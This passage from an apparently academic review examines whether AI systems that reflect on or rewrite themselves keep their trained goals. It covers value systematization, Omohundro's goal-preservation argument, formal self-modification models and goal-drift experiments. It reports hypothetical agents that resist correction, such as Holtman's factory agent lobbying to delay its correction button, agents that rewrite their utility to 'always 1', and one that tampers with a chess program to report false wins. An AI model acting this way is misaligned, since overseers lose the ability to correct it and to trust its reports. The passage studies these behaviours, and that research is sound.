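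Herd also lists benign conclusions. The assistant may decide that its goal, to the extent it has one, is to follow instructions, or to be helpful, harmless and honest in the sense its creators intended. An assistant that reached either conclusion would presumably take the question of bed rails back to the hospital's managers.

To weigh the benign conclusions against the others, Herd suggests counting the plausible goals that would have produced the same behavior in training, then asking whether the intended goal is more likely than all the others combined. He doesn't like how his own count is coming out, though he calls it "incredibly inexact." The count shows that more than one outcome is possible, but it doesn't measure how likely each goal is. Inductive bias might strongly favor one reading of "harmless" over twenty others that fit the training data equally well. Measuring that preference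 is a task for deep learning science, so this mechanism adds to the field's work but doesn't prevent it from finding the answer.

### Value systematization

The third mechanism replaces several values with one. In *Value systematization*, Ngo (2023) defines the term as the process of an agent learning to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Physicists did something similar with beliefs when they came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. His clearest example in ethics is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and come to care mainly about maximizing welfare.

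An agent forming new values has to balance simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, which means preserving the values and goals it already has, much as scientists balance a theory's simplicity against its fit with the data. Conservatism is a weaker check than data, because an oversimplified theory makes false predictions that observers can catch, while an oversimplified value conflicts only with the values it is replacing. Ngo gives the example of someone who cares about honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, concludes that honesty matters only for its effects, and begins to lie whenever lying is useful.

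Ngo expects AI systems to start out with some values that people approve of everywhere, such as obedience, some that people approve of only in certain settings, such as curiosity, and some that trainers rewarded by mistake, such as appearing trustworthy. Systematization could then go well or badly. A system might combine human morality with a habit of cooperating with other AIs into benevolence toward all agents. Or it might combine a wish for emotional connection with a wish to appear trustworthy into a desire for influence over people.

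The hospital assistant has learned many small habits of harmlessness. It doesn't insult people, it warns them about dangerous doses, it refuses to help poisoners, and it accepts a patient's "no." If it replaced these habits with the single value "minimize injury," it would still have clear reasons to warn patients and refuse poisoners, but only a weak reason to avoid insults and none to accept a patient's "no." "Do to people only what they would agree to" preserves more of the habits but leaves unclear how to treat an unconscious patient. An assistant that cared mostly about simplicity might choose the first value, and a more conservative one might choose the second.

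A commenter on Ngo's post asked why an agent would make such a trade at all. If it values X, Y and Z for their own sake, and W is a simple rule that generates all three, switching to W gains it nothing. It can use W as shorthand and keep its values as they were. The commenter wrote this idea as a formula, which in simplified notation is

u′(h) = E[u(l) | h]

Here l is a detailed state of the world, such as what happens to each patient. h is a summary, such as the number of nurses on a ward, and u is the worth the agent places on detailed states. The summary's worth, u′, is the average worth of the detailed states that tend to go with it. An administrator can plan with u′ and still care only about patients. According to the commenter, people shift from valuing the detailed states to valuing the summary because they forget where the summary came from, and an ideal agent would not forget.

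Ngo replied that the original values often don't give an answer. A person with two conflicting moral rules has no procedure for deciding between them, and a broader value supplies one. He also argued that a new theory can change the concepts it builds on. Before Darwin, people thought of organisms as well fitted to their surroundings, but this idea was mixed with theology. Darwin's theory placed the idea in a wider setting and also showed people that it had never been well defined. Another commenter asked why a lack of definition needs fixing, when people manage every day by following whichever value feels stronger at the moment.

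That works for a person making one decision at a time, but it works badly for someone writing a policy on bed rails for 30 wards, because they have to state in advance which value takes priority. Ngo's reply is therefore most persuasive for systems with wide responsibilities, whose goals also matter most.

Ngo himself gives reasons to expect less systematization in AI systems than in people. Artificial networks have more capacity and more data than brains, so they may have less need to simplify. He also describes an opposite process, value concretization. If a system with the goal of acquiring resources in general is trained further where money is the only resource, its goal might narrow to money. He suggests the same process could push a deceptive system back toward alignment, since having good behavior as a direct goal may be simpler than behaving well for the sake of a distant goal that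 rarely affects what the system does.

Ngo describes systematization mainly as something gradient descent could do to a network, though in some cases a system could do it by deliberate reasoning. One commenter accepted his account of training but not of reflection, arguing that an AI that suddenly gains the power to modify itself might follow idiosyncratic considerations with no human-like guardrails. Ngo thought his account described human reflection well and asked why it shouldn't apply to AI systems. He agrees that the whole idea is very speculative.

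### Preferences about preferences

An agent that could revise its values in several ways needs a basis for choosing one. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares approach this through standard decision theory, in which an agent has a fixed utility function that assigns a value to every outcome. If the agent hears that the shop has run out of orange juice, it sees less point in going there but likes juice as much as before. Human values are less fixed. Someone who drives to the same shop a hundred times may grow fond of the route and miss it after moving away. People who started out indifferent to anyone outside their own tribe have also come to care about the victims of slavery.

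Theorists can model some of this by adding meta-utilities, which describe how an agent would prefer its utilities to change, but this makes forecasting much harder. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who study our ancestors a million years ago and try to predict modern human values. Besides knowing what those ancestors wanted, the aliens would have to work out which moral arguments people would later invent and which of them people would find persuasive.

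An AI's preferences about its preferences come from the same training as the rest of it, and Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason to expect them to be kinder. Chatbots sometimes inflame users' delusions and sometimes make things up. If these two faults come from separate drives and those drives conflict, the system will resolve the conflict using its other drives, which may be just as odd. Yudkowsky and Soares write that even if developers had instilled some humane goals, a system that began to reflect might undo all that progress "in an afternoon."

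The hospital assistant feels, or at least acts as if it feels, some reluctance to restrain a patient who wants to walk. It might see this reluctance as part of caring about people, and protect it. Or it might see it as a crude rule left over from training that its statistics on falls have made obsolete, and remove it, as the AI in the earlier example removed its curiosity. Two assistants that had behaved identically until then could choose differently.

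Chance may also matter. Yudkowsky and Soares drew on childhood memories to suggest that a great deal can depend on which thought comes first. The assistant might begin with the case of a man who got up alone at night, fell and died, or with the case of a woman who spent months strapped to a bed for her own safety. The first case could suggest a principle, and the second would then look like an awkward exception to it. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* offers a reason why such accidents could last. Balancing two values, such as preserving cultures and respecting individual freedom, is complicated, and an agent can make the task much easier by dropping one of them. A dropped value is unlikely to return, so early noise in a long process can produce a great divergence at the end.

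An AI's conclusions about its goals could depend on the order in which it considers cases. This is most plausible for a system that writes down each conclusion and builds on it. A careful system could deliberate a hundred times, taking the cases in a different order each time, and distrust any result that depended on the order. Whether a system would take such care depends on how it reasons, which its training shapes. Yudkowsky and Soares give no estimate of how sensitive an AI's reflection would be to order.

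### Many stable end points

The last mechanism concerns what happens when reflection has gone wrong. Yudkowsky described it in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2022. Like Soares, he thinks the world pulls systems toward accurate beliefs but not toward any particular goals. In his phrase, "reality hits back" at a wrong belief, but not at a goal that fits the training cases and fails on a wider range. He says there are many "reflectively coherent fixpoints," meaning sets of goals that an agent would go on endorsing if it already had them.

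An earlier entry, *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016), draws a similar distinction between concepts. If a concept's boundary depends on physics, an AI that learns the physics will see a simple definition of it. But if the boundary depends on value judgments, as the boundary of "harmless" surely does, there may be no simple definition to find, however much the AI learns.

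Suppose the assistant has settled on letting as little harm happen as possible. It will learn from the hospital's records whether bed rails prevent falls. The records may also show that patients who stay in bed grow weaker, so restraint causes more injuries than it prevents. The assistant would then correct its belief and take the rails down. No record will show that a patient's wish to walk matters in itself. Patients and nurses will certainly object, but their objections will change the assistant's values only if it already cares what they think. An assistant that had settled on doing no harm itself would find its position equally stable.

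This mechanism alone doesn't change a system's goals. An AI could still start with exactly the goals its developers intended and keep them, depending on how strongly agents tend to protect their goals. Yudkowsky claims that if another mechanism does change the system's goals, greater intelligence won't restore them. People might still notice the bad goal and retrain the system, but only if the goal affects its behavior in a case they check.

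### How good the goals need to be

Karnofsky also disagrees with Soares about how much alignment is enough. He wants an AI that avoids "pretty obviously unintended/dangerous actions," such as designing and deploying a bioweapon, and he thinks a realistic amount of training might achieve this. He calls this "kind of a low bar," since it requires neither perfect values nor a willingness to be shut down in every conceivable circumstance. But he admits he can't define such actions simply. For example, developing a poisonous chemical with other uses may be fine in one setting and alarming in another.

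Soares has two main replies. The first extends the contrast between beliefs and goals. A system detects when it is failing to gain knowledge or options, but no similar signal reveals a flaw in its avoidance of dangerous acts. The second is that decent behavior is weak evidence of decent motives. If Alice secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, she still wouldn't murder strangers for their money, because that would be a poor way to get paperclips. A model could therefore predict her good conduct accurately without learning what makes a good person good.

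In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith makes a fuller case for the low bar. He grants that current methods will probably give AI systems somewhat alien motivations, and that extreme pursuit of slightly wrong long-term goals would be disastrous. But he thinks safety depends mostly on AI systems being motivated to reject rogue options such as resisting shutdown, and this motivation concerns actions more than outcomes. It can work even if its details are somewhat inhuman, just as image classifiers are reliable enough for many uses despite making mistakes that no person would make. He adds that language models learn concepts such as harmlessness early in training, whereas evolution could not have aimed people at genetic fitness because they acquired that concept only recently.

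By this standard, an assistant that misjudged some questions of consent but always took the rails down when the hospital's managers told it to would be only a poor administrator. Carlsmith does not claim that this solves the problem. An agent with long-term goals may look for a route that its scruples don't quite forbid, and people will find it harder to predict how alien motivations apply in a new case. He still thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs to turn down power when their drives are strange.

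The low bar is a good answer to the claim that the slightest change of goals would be fatal, but a less complete answer to premise 3, because a system can also ask why a prohibition exists. If the hospital assistant concludes that it obeys the managers because they usually know more than it does, its obedience has the same weakness as its respect for consent.

### Whether people would pass the test

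Some readers of Karnofsky's write-up wondered whether people's own values would survive this kind of reflection. One of them proposed a purer version of the experiment, in which Alice herself thinks 100 times faster. Karnofsky thought that he and Soares would both consider this safe. Others were less sure, because a person who thinks for that long can go in a strange direction with nothing to correct them, and some people have reasoned their way to extreme conduct in an ordinary lifetime. Karnofsky answered that this worry resembles unease about what our descendants will value many generations from now. People usually expect a misaligned AI to diverge further than that, and in worse directions, which is the main reason they want to align AI.

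Yudkowsky and Soares agree that some people grow kinder as they grow wiser, but they deny that this holds for minds in general. A serial killer who became more intelligent and disciplined would probably become more dangerous. Herd argues that we expect a kind ten-year-old to be a decent adult at 20 because the child's brain will keep producing empathy and pleasure in other people's approval. A language model lacks those brain mechanisms, so he thinks a better comparison might be a brilliant, highly neurodivergent child raised in a cult, whom we hope will have the same values at 20 as at four.

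The evidence from humans is mixed and may not apply to AI. It suggests that nobody should require an AI's goals to stay exactly the same under reflection, since people's own goals change when they reflect and most people do no great harm. But it gives little reason to assume that an AI's goals will change only as much as ours do.

### Discovering a goal and acquiring one

In all five mechanisms, a system may be finding out what its goals already implied, or it may be getting new ones. A reader of Herd's essay drew a related distinction between reasoning about a top-level goal and changing it. People can ask why they get thirsty and wish they didn't, but they can't decide to stop getting thirsty. The reader thought language models might be similar. Developers have used enormous amounts of computation to train them to follow instructions, so the reader thought a model was unlikely to stop following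 instructions just by reasoning about them, though it might well misinterpret them.

Herd replied that a system acts partly on the goals it states to itself, and that it can be wrong about them. Hunger strikers still feel hungry, but they have adopted a goal that overrides the hunger, and some have died for it. An AI agent might take "solve the following coding problem" as its deepest aim because its software keeps repeating the phrase, then notice this and conclude that its real aim is something else. Herd afterward replaced "changing" with "re-interpreting" in many places in the essay, but not all.

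The same question came up in the comments on Ngo's post, with the example of someone who wants a particular gear in a machine to keep turning. As she learns more about the machine, she finds that she cares about whichever gear drives the piston, and wouldn't mind if an identical part replaced the original. Ngo counted this as a change in what she values. A commenter thought she had only learned what she had valued all along, since people can't inspect their values directly.

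Whether the hospital assistant discovers what its goal already meant or acquires a new one matters a great deal for prediction. If it discovers that "harmless" had always meant "let as little harm happen as possible," then training had fixed the answer and the developers failed to see it. The result could be just as dangerous as a newly acquired goal, but another copy of the assistant would sooner or later discover the same thing, and a good enough science of how networks generalize could have predicted it. If the assistant instead acquires the rule because of the case it happened to consider first, another copy might acquire the opposite rule, and studying training alone would not reveal which. Training might also have left the meaning of "harmless" in a hospital undecided until the assistant reflected on it. For prediction, this is the same as acquiring a goal, because training did not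 determine the answer.

An argument that reflection is dangerous therefore requires only that a system discover goals it already has. The argument against deep learning science requires that the system acquire new ones, at least to support its claim that training does not determine where reflection ends. Imagining larger situations does not give the system new goals, since Herd himself describes it as exposing how training generalized. Asking why it has a goal produces a new one only when the system runs out of parent goals to find and has to make one up. Systematization supports the claim only if copies of one system would settle on different simple values, and a consistent bias toward simplicity might lead them all to the same ones. The influence of chance would be enough by itself to support the claim, but it has the least evidence.

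Researchers could look for that influence by adapting the earlier test with many copies of one model, changing only the order in which each copy reads the hospital cases. If nearly all the copies reached the same rule about consent, they probably discovered it, but if their rules depended on whether they first read about the man who fell or the woman in the straps, they acquired those rules.

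## When a self-modifying agent keeps its goals

An agent that can change its goals may have a good reason to keep them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books and meets an arsonist, who suggests that it burn them instead. If the agent adopted this goal, it would spend the rest of its existence destroying what it now wants to protect. An agent that foresees this and judges the suggestion by its present goal will refuse. Omohundro's paper *The basic AI drives* (2008) concludes that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their goals in this way.

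A goal or trait is reflectively stable if a system would keep it when it could change it. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) call much the same idea "tiling," because the property repeats over time like tiles across a floor. They warn that a property rarely tiles without others. For example, an agent might keep its honesty only because it expects its later selves to reason as well as it does now, in which case its good reasoning has to last too.

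Goal preservation is a serious problem for the argument that self-modifying systems escape their training. According to Premise 4, a system can make changes to its goals last. But if Omohundro is right, the system will use that power to keep its existing goals while it replaces its code, hardware and learning methods. A researcher who could predict from the training run the goals that training gave the system would therefore also know its goals after many redesigns.

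### Omohundro's argument and its exceptions

Omohundro assumes little about the system except that it has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it, whether its designers used neural networks, logical rules or anything else. Changing its own software is an unusually important action for such a system because the change affects everything it does later. A faster way of learning would keep helping it achieve its current goal, while even a subtle change of goal would keep getting in the way. Omohundro therefore expects the system to study itself closely and then try to improve itself.

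Omohundro also expects a self-modifying agent to make its goals explicit. When its future versions modify themselves in turn, they can serve its present goals only if it has stated those goals clearly. He considers a utility function the natural way to express them.

Omohundro allows three exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the system whenever its stored utility function has the value zero. A very large utility function might take up so much memory that the system would delete parts it never expected to use. He considers both cases unlikely. In the third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, an agent deters attackers by giving itself a real desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm the agent, and letting them see it.

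*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) extends the third exception to bargaining, promises and blackmail. An AI whose goals others can partly observe might protect itself from blackmailers by modifying itself to hate giving in more than anything they could threaten. This extended exception is harder to dismiss than the first two, since it could apply to almost any goal in a world with several powerful agents. The AI makes the change to serve its old goal, but may act on the new one long after the blackmailers have gone.

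### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

Omohundro's book lover judges the future by its current goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines what happens to agents that don't judge the future this way.

In their model, an agent and its environment take turns. One part of each action affects the world, such as a chess move, and the other sets the utility function, or the whole decision rule, that the agent will use at the next step. The agent can choose the current one again to make no change. The environment then returns an observation. The utility function scores each step between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies a score k steps away by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later scores count for less. Self-modification does not directly raise or lower the score.

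As a deliberate exaggeration, the model assumes the agent can modify itself in any way at any time. A proof that such an agent won't change its goal therefore also applies to agents with less control over themselves. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here, because an agent that learns by a fixed rule is still following that rule.

The paper's example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and earns rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it types the command depends on how it values its options:

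- Hedonistic agent: E_same[u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …]
- Ignorant agent: E_same[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …]
- Realistic agent: E_actual[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …]

Here h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the histories up to each step, u₁ is the agent's present utility function, and u₂, u₃ and u₄ are its later ones. E_same is the average result if the agent keeps using its present decision rule to choose actions. E_actual is the average result if it chooses each action using the rule it has at that time.

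A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the goal it will have then. An ignorant agent scores the future by its present goal but doesn't realize that a modification will change how it acts. A realistic agent also scores the future by its present goal, but it foresees how a modification will change its actions.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Let γ be 0.9, so that a steady score of s at every step is worth s + 0.9s + 0.81s + …, which adds up to s / (1 − 0.9), or 10s. Suppose the agent plays well enough to earn 0.6 a step, which makes keeping its goal worth 6. If it rewrote its goal it would stop caring about chess, and its careless moves would earn only 0.1 a step by the original goal. Counting from the first step after the rewrite, the agents value their options like this:

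| Agent | Keep the goal | Rewrite it to "always 1" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps the goal |

The ignorant agent expects to earn 6 whether or not it rewrites its goal, because it assumes that it will go on playing as before. If it does rewrite its goal, it will earn 1. The realistic agent refuses this rewrite but would accept one that kept its goal and raised its earnings to 0.7 a step, since that would be worth 7. It can become far more able than its training made it and still keep its original goal.

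The paper proves a theorem about each agent. For a hedonistic agent, always choosing the "always 1" goal is an optimal policy, because it reaches 1 / (1 − γ), the highest value possible. Such an agent might then care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop. Or it might not care whether anyone switched it off. For an ignorant agent, two policies that differ only in a modification have equal value, so the agent may damage itself by accident.

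The theorem about realistic agents supports Omohundro. If the agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will do as well by the original utility function as the first would have done. In the proof, an agent that has acted optimally so far won't adopt a new policy that would do worse after even one possible observation. The agent gives every observation some probability, so adopting that policy would lower its expected utility. The same reasoning applies at the next step. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent reaches.

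Everitt and colleagues admit that realistic agents do well by their original goal almost by definition, since that is what their value function measures. The more useful result is that, to preserve its goal, an agent must foresee what a modification will do and judge the result by its current goal. Intelligence may well give an agent that foresight, but it isn't obvious that it also makes the agent judge by its current goal.

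### Whether rationality requires it

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal never fails to pursue a goal it still has.

In the online discussion of the paper, a critic simplified one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal before she finishes. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, as her goal requires, and stops on the second, when she no longer wants a blue wall. According to the paper, she is never irrational. The critic replied that she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall then and needed to keep the goal to get one.

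Another participant distinguished an agent that maximizes the future as scored by its starting values from one that maximizes the future as scored by whatever values it has at each moment. The second agent would switch at once to goals that were very easy to achieve, much like the hedonistic chess player. Southan answered that the paper isn't about hedonistic agents. It claims only that AI systems wouldn't be irrational if they changed their goals, and doesn't predict that they will. Southan also accepted that a superintelligence might preserve its goals for other reasons.

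The critic seems right about Marian if wanting a blue wall includes caring today whether the wall will be blue tomorrow. Most people's important goals are like that. But a system could have a goal only in the sense that a target guides its actions while the target is there, and such a system would have no reason to press the button. Omohundro's argument therefore covers only intelligent systems that care now about whether their goals will be met later, and training may or may not produce them.

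### Preserving the mistakes

Goal preservation would make a system easier to predict from its training, but it would also make mistakes in the training harder to repair. If developers gave a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it would resist their attempts to replace it. Everitt and colleagues add that if developers meant the agent's goals to improve as it learned, it might modify itself to stop learning them. Their theorem also does not rule out the chess player tampering with the chessboard program so that it reports wins that never happened. This would corrupt the information the player receives without changing its utility function.

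*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates this resistance with an all-knowing agent that runs a car factory. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. If people decide against petrol cars, they press a button, and each new petrol car then loses the agent 2 points. Without lobbying, people press the button after six steps. When the agent can lobby them, it gives up some production to delay the press. When one round of lobbying can delay the press by two steps, nobody presses the button during the factory's 25-step life. When people do press it, the agent stops resisting and switches to electric cars as intended.

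Raising the post-press reward for electric cars to exactly 2 removed the agent's incentive to lobby, but a higher reward made it lobby for an earlier press. Developers can't rely on finding the right reward in advance, so Holtman adds a safety layer that makes the agent calculate it when the button is pressed. He proves that the layer works in a large class of simulated worlds without hostile forces, and the agents have an incentive to protect its key parts. A self-modifying agent can therefore have reason to stay willing to accept correction, at least in a model where the designer writes the utility function by hand.

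### Agents that make small mistakes

The theorem about realistic agents assumes a perfect optimizer. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens when the agent falls slightly short. Their agent starts out as an "ε-optimizer," which means that its choices are worth at most ε less than the best possible ones, counting the discounted future. They prove that by step t, the value it can expect to lose from then on, compared with keeping its original policy, is at most

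min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ))

and that some agents come close to losing that much. The first term grows exponentially. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, the limit is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45. From step 67 it is 10, which is everything the agent could possibly earn. With γ at 0.99, a total loss takes more than 900 steps.

The limit grows because the agent discounts future losses. A loss of δ at step t lowers today's total by only γ^(t−1)δ, so an agent with a small tolerance for error can still commit itself to a huge mistake if the mistake is far enough in the future. An agent that can't modify itself would still have its original small tolerance when it reached that decision, but a self-modifying agent may already have replaced its policy with a worse one.

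Errors of knowledge don't build up in this way. If the agent optimizes perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε / (1 − γ), or 0.2 with the same figures, however long it runs, because it keeps its slightly wrong goal unchanged. The same is true of an agent with slightly wrong beliefs about the world. A system that reasons carefully is therefore more predictable, even with a flawed goal, than one that has a perfect goal but reasons carelessly.

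Tětek and colleagues' result depends on many assumptions. They assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that its utility function doesn't penalize modification. They also assume that it discounts the future exponentially, runs without a time limit, makes errors only within fixed bounds, and is never corrected by people. They analyze the worst case and note that not every such agent will do this badly. They also use lost value as a stand-in for misalignment, although an agent can lose value simply by becoming less competent. The theorem therefore shows that a small imperfection is enough to remove the guarantee of goal preservation, but not that real systems will drift or which goals they would drift toward.

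In this model, an agent may not be able to make up for its own fallibility by checking every edit twice, because the same error affects the checking. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that understood its own limits more accurately would be more reluctant to modify itself.

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, would let a system's goals change as long as they changed slowly. He proposes giving the system metagoals, which are goals about how to manage its other goals, and sketches the supporting mathematics without full proofs. Part of the mathematics uses the contraction mapping theorem. Under this theorem, a process that shrinks the distance between any two points by at least a fixed proportion at every step always settles at the same end point, wherever it starts.

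That kind of stability would do little to help someone forecast from the goals that training produced. If each round of revision halved the difference between two systems' goals, less than a thousandth of it would remain after ten rounds. Both systems would end up with stable goals, but their original goals would hardly have affected what those were. A forecaster would instead need to know how the systems revise their goals.

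### Proving that a successor is trustworthy

Before an agent accepts a modification, it must also judge whether the new version will behave as expected. In a 2013 draft on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem for agents that reason by formal proof. In their setup, a parent agent tries to build a child that uses the same axioms and methods of proof as its parent and acts only after proving that the action is safe.

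The parent can't check every action in advance, since a child that did only what its parent had already worked out would be no improvement. Instead, the parent needs a general principle that any action the child proves safe is safe. Because both use the same proof system, the parent would have to trust its own system in general.

A theorem by the mathematician Martin Löb rules this out for any formal system strong enough to handle ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true," then it can already prove φ. The argument uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If L has a proof, then φ is true." The system can show that a proof of L would lead to a proof of φ. If it can also prove that a proof of φ would make φ true, it can conclude that if L has a proof, φ is true. That conclusion is L itself, so the system has proved L, and φ follows. A system that could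 prove its own proofs reliable for every statement could therefore prove anything, including that 1 equals 2.

This is the Löbian obstacle. The parent can trust a child that reasons from weaker axioms, but that child can trust only a still weaker one, so the sequence ends after a finite number of generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to continue it, but none that would be desirable in a real agent. One method leaves the agent convinced that standard set theory is inconsistent.

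Today's AI systems don't decide what to do by formal proof, so the obstacle may not affect them. Demski and colleagues note, following Stuart Armstrong, that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch proofs that certain such agents never strictly prefer to modify themselves, but the proofs rely on strong assumptions. In their most realistic theorem, a modification can change only one of the agent's responses. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice as well as if it knew what that choice would be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move is before you know the move. They say such theorems are still a long way from being useful as practical advice.

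Predictions about a self-modifying agent depend mainly on what it does when it can't be sure an edit is harmless. A very cautious agent would decline the edit and keep its current goals, while a bolder one would accept edits that were probably harmless. If each edit had a one in 1,000 chance of damaging its goals, the agent would have only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 edits with its goals intact. At one in a million, the chance would be 99.9%. An agent that planned to redesign itself many times would therefore need to check its edits to a very high standard, though it wouldn't need certainty.

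### Whether trained networks have goals to protect

All of these theorems concern agents with a definite utility function. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows what each modification will do, an assumption they suggest relaxing next. Nobody writes a utility function into a trained network, and the goals it learns may be vague or conflicting. Omohundro anticipated this, saying that the first systems might have goals buried in a complicated algorithm and would want to clarify them before modifying themselves.

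Clarifying a goal can change it. Omohundro describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles without ending up anywhere better. Reversing any one of these preferences would solve the problem, but the favorite city would then be Memphis, New York or Chicago, depending on which one the traveler reversed. Omohundro's argument gives the traveler a reason to fix the preferences and then keep the new ones from changing, but it doesn't indicate which preference to reverse.

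The hospital assistant has the same difficulty with "harmless." It has no definite goal to preserve until it settles on one of its two rules. This may explain how Yudkowsky and Soares can expect an AI to keep its goal of baking giant cheesecakes and also expect reflection to undo humane goals in an afternoon. The cheesecake goal is settled, while the humane goals could be a loose collection of drives. If so, an AI's goals would change until they settled, and only then would the AI preserve them, so the period just after training would matter most.

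An agent with unsettled goals could still resist changing them. Omohundro expects a system to remove its inconsistencies only if this doesn't take too many resources, and a circular preference wastes none if the agent never acts on it. An assistant that cared about both of its rules might prefer an occasional awkward decision to losing either rule. It could also ask the hospital's managers to decide the hard cases, and preserve its habit of asking.

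It is also unclear which of the three agents a trained network would resemble. Everitt and colleagues link the hedonistic agent to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the agent's utility is the reward it receives. But a network trained with rewards does not necessarily value reward. For example, the agent that learned to open boxes kept collecting keys when they no longer earned it any reward. Whatever its goals, a language model would behave like the ignorant agent if it edited its notes to finish today's task without considering how tomorrow's session would use them.

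One participant in the discussion of the timing problem thought that current AI systems, to the extent that they care about anything, care about it the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. On this view, they would refuse to become systems that no longer cared about it. To do this reliably, a network would have to foresee the effects of edits to itself and judge them by its present goals. Training could produce only one of these abilities, or both but only for some goals. A system might then refuse an edit that would make it dishonest but accept, without much thought, one that would make it less curious.

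## Experiments on models that reason about their values or rewrite their instructions

Since 2024, researchers have tested what language models do when they reconsider a plan or get the chance to rewrite their own instructions. Proofs about idealized agents can't show what a trained network will do in either case. The experiments are mainly relevant to premises 2, 3 and 4: that a capable system examines its goals, that doing so can change them in ways training does not determine, and that the change can last.

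### From subgoals to parent goals

*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure something like premise 2. It models an agent's plans as a stack, with the broadest aim at the top and the immediate step at the bottom. On a long task, an agent has to notice when a step is failing and return to the aim above it. Ideally, it would do this exactly when reconsidering that aim would change what it does next. An agent that had learned this rule thoroughly might apply it at every level of the stack and drop an aim that had kept it aligned.

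To see whether models follow the rule, the researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 quadratic equations and told them to try factoring first. They recorded where each model switched to the quadratic formula, then cut the transcripts at intervals and asked the model whether it should change its approach. GPT-4 said yes more often just before the point where it had switched. GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern. The equations were supposed to be impossible to factor, but both worked examples in the paper factor easily, so some switches may have been unnecessary.

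A second test looked for circular preferences like those of Omohundro's traveler. The models chose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion, using 50 random sets of six cards. GPT-4's choices contained far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo's. When shown a cycle, GPT-4 always chose to remove it, under all six wordings of the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo did so less reliably.

Lucassen and colleagues concluded, with many caveats, that more capable models might be more likely to revise unstable goals. The evidence is limited. They compared two models, and results in the first test varied so much with the wording of the question that they picked one wording arbitrarily. The highest goal in that test was to solve an equation. A model that makes its preferences about playing cards consistent may not do the same when honesty conflicts with kindness.

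In 2024, researchers could still describe language models as surprisingly weak at long tasks. Models have since largely acquired this skill, whose side effects worried those researchers. But later experiments have mostly studied agents that lose sight of a goal rather than agents that question one.

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), agents traded stocks in a simulation, with a goal set by a system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation or task. Every agent drifted from its goal to some degree after facing competing objectives or spending a long time on an intermediate goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could hold its goal well for up to 100,000 tokens (word fragments), while GPT-4o mini drifted at every length tested. The agents were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to make bad trades.

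More recent agents resist this pressure better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that they kept to the goal of maximizing a fictional hedge fund's profits. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted its drift.

These agents came to treat a means to their goal as the goal itself. Herd's imagined agent instead reasons from the means to the goal, then questions the goal. The trading experiments therefore show that an agent's working goal can change while its weights stay the same, but they don't show that reflection changes it.

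### Reasoning before answering

Two studies from 2026 come closer to testing premise 3 by comparing what models do with and without step-by-step reasoning. Both use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, which includes achievement, security and benevolence.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 survey questions to each of 106 models to build a value profile of it. In part of the study, they compared the models' direct answers with answers given after writing out their reasoning. On average, reasoning raised the score for hedonism by 0.056 and for achievement by 0.047. The researchers describe a shift toward self-enhancement and "conservation," Schwartz's term for security, conformity and tradition. The self-enhancement label fits loosely, since the score for power, the most obviously self-enhancing value, fell by 0.014.

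Training influenced the direction of the shift. Models trained to follow instructions moved toward the human reference profile, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's shift was within 9.2 degrees of that direction. Models without this training moved less consistently, and Qwen3-8B-Base's shift was 17.3 degrees off. Zhang and colleagues also found that adding reasoning to their formula for predicting a model's values improved its fit or left it unchanged for all ten values. This is weak evidence, because an extra term rarely worsens a formula's fit to the data used to build it.

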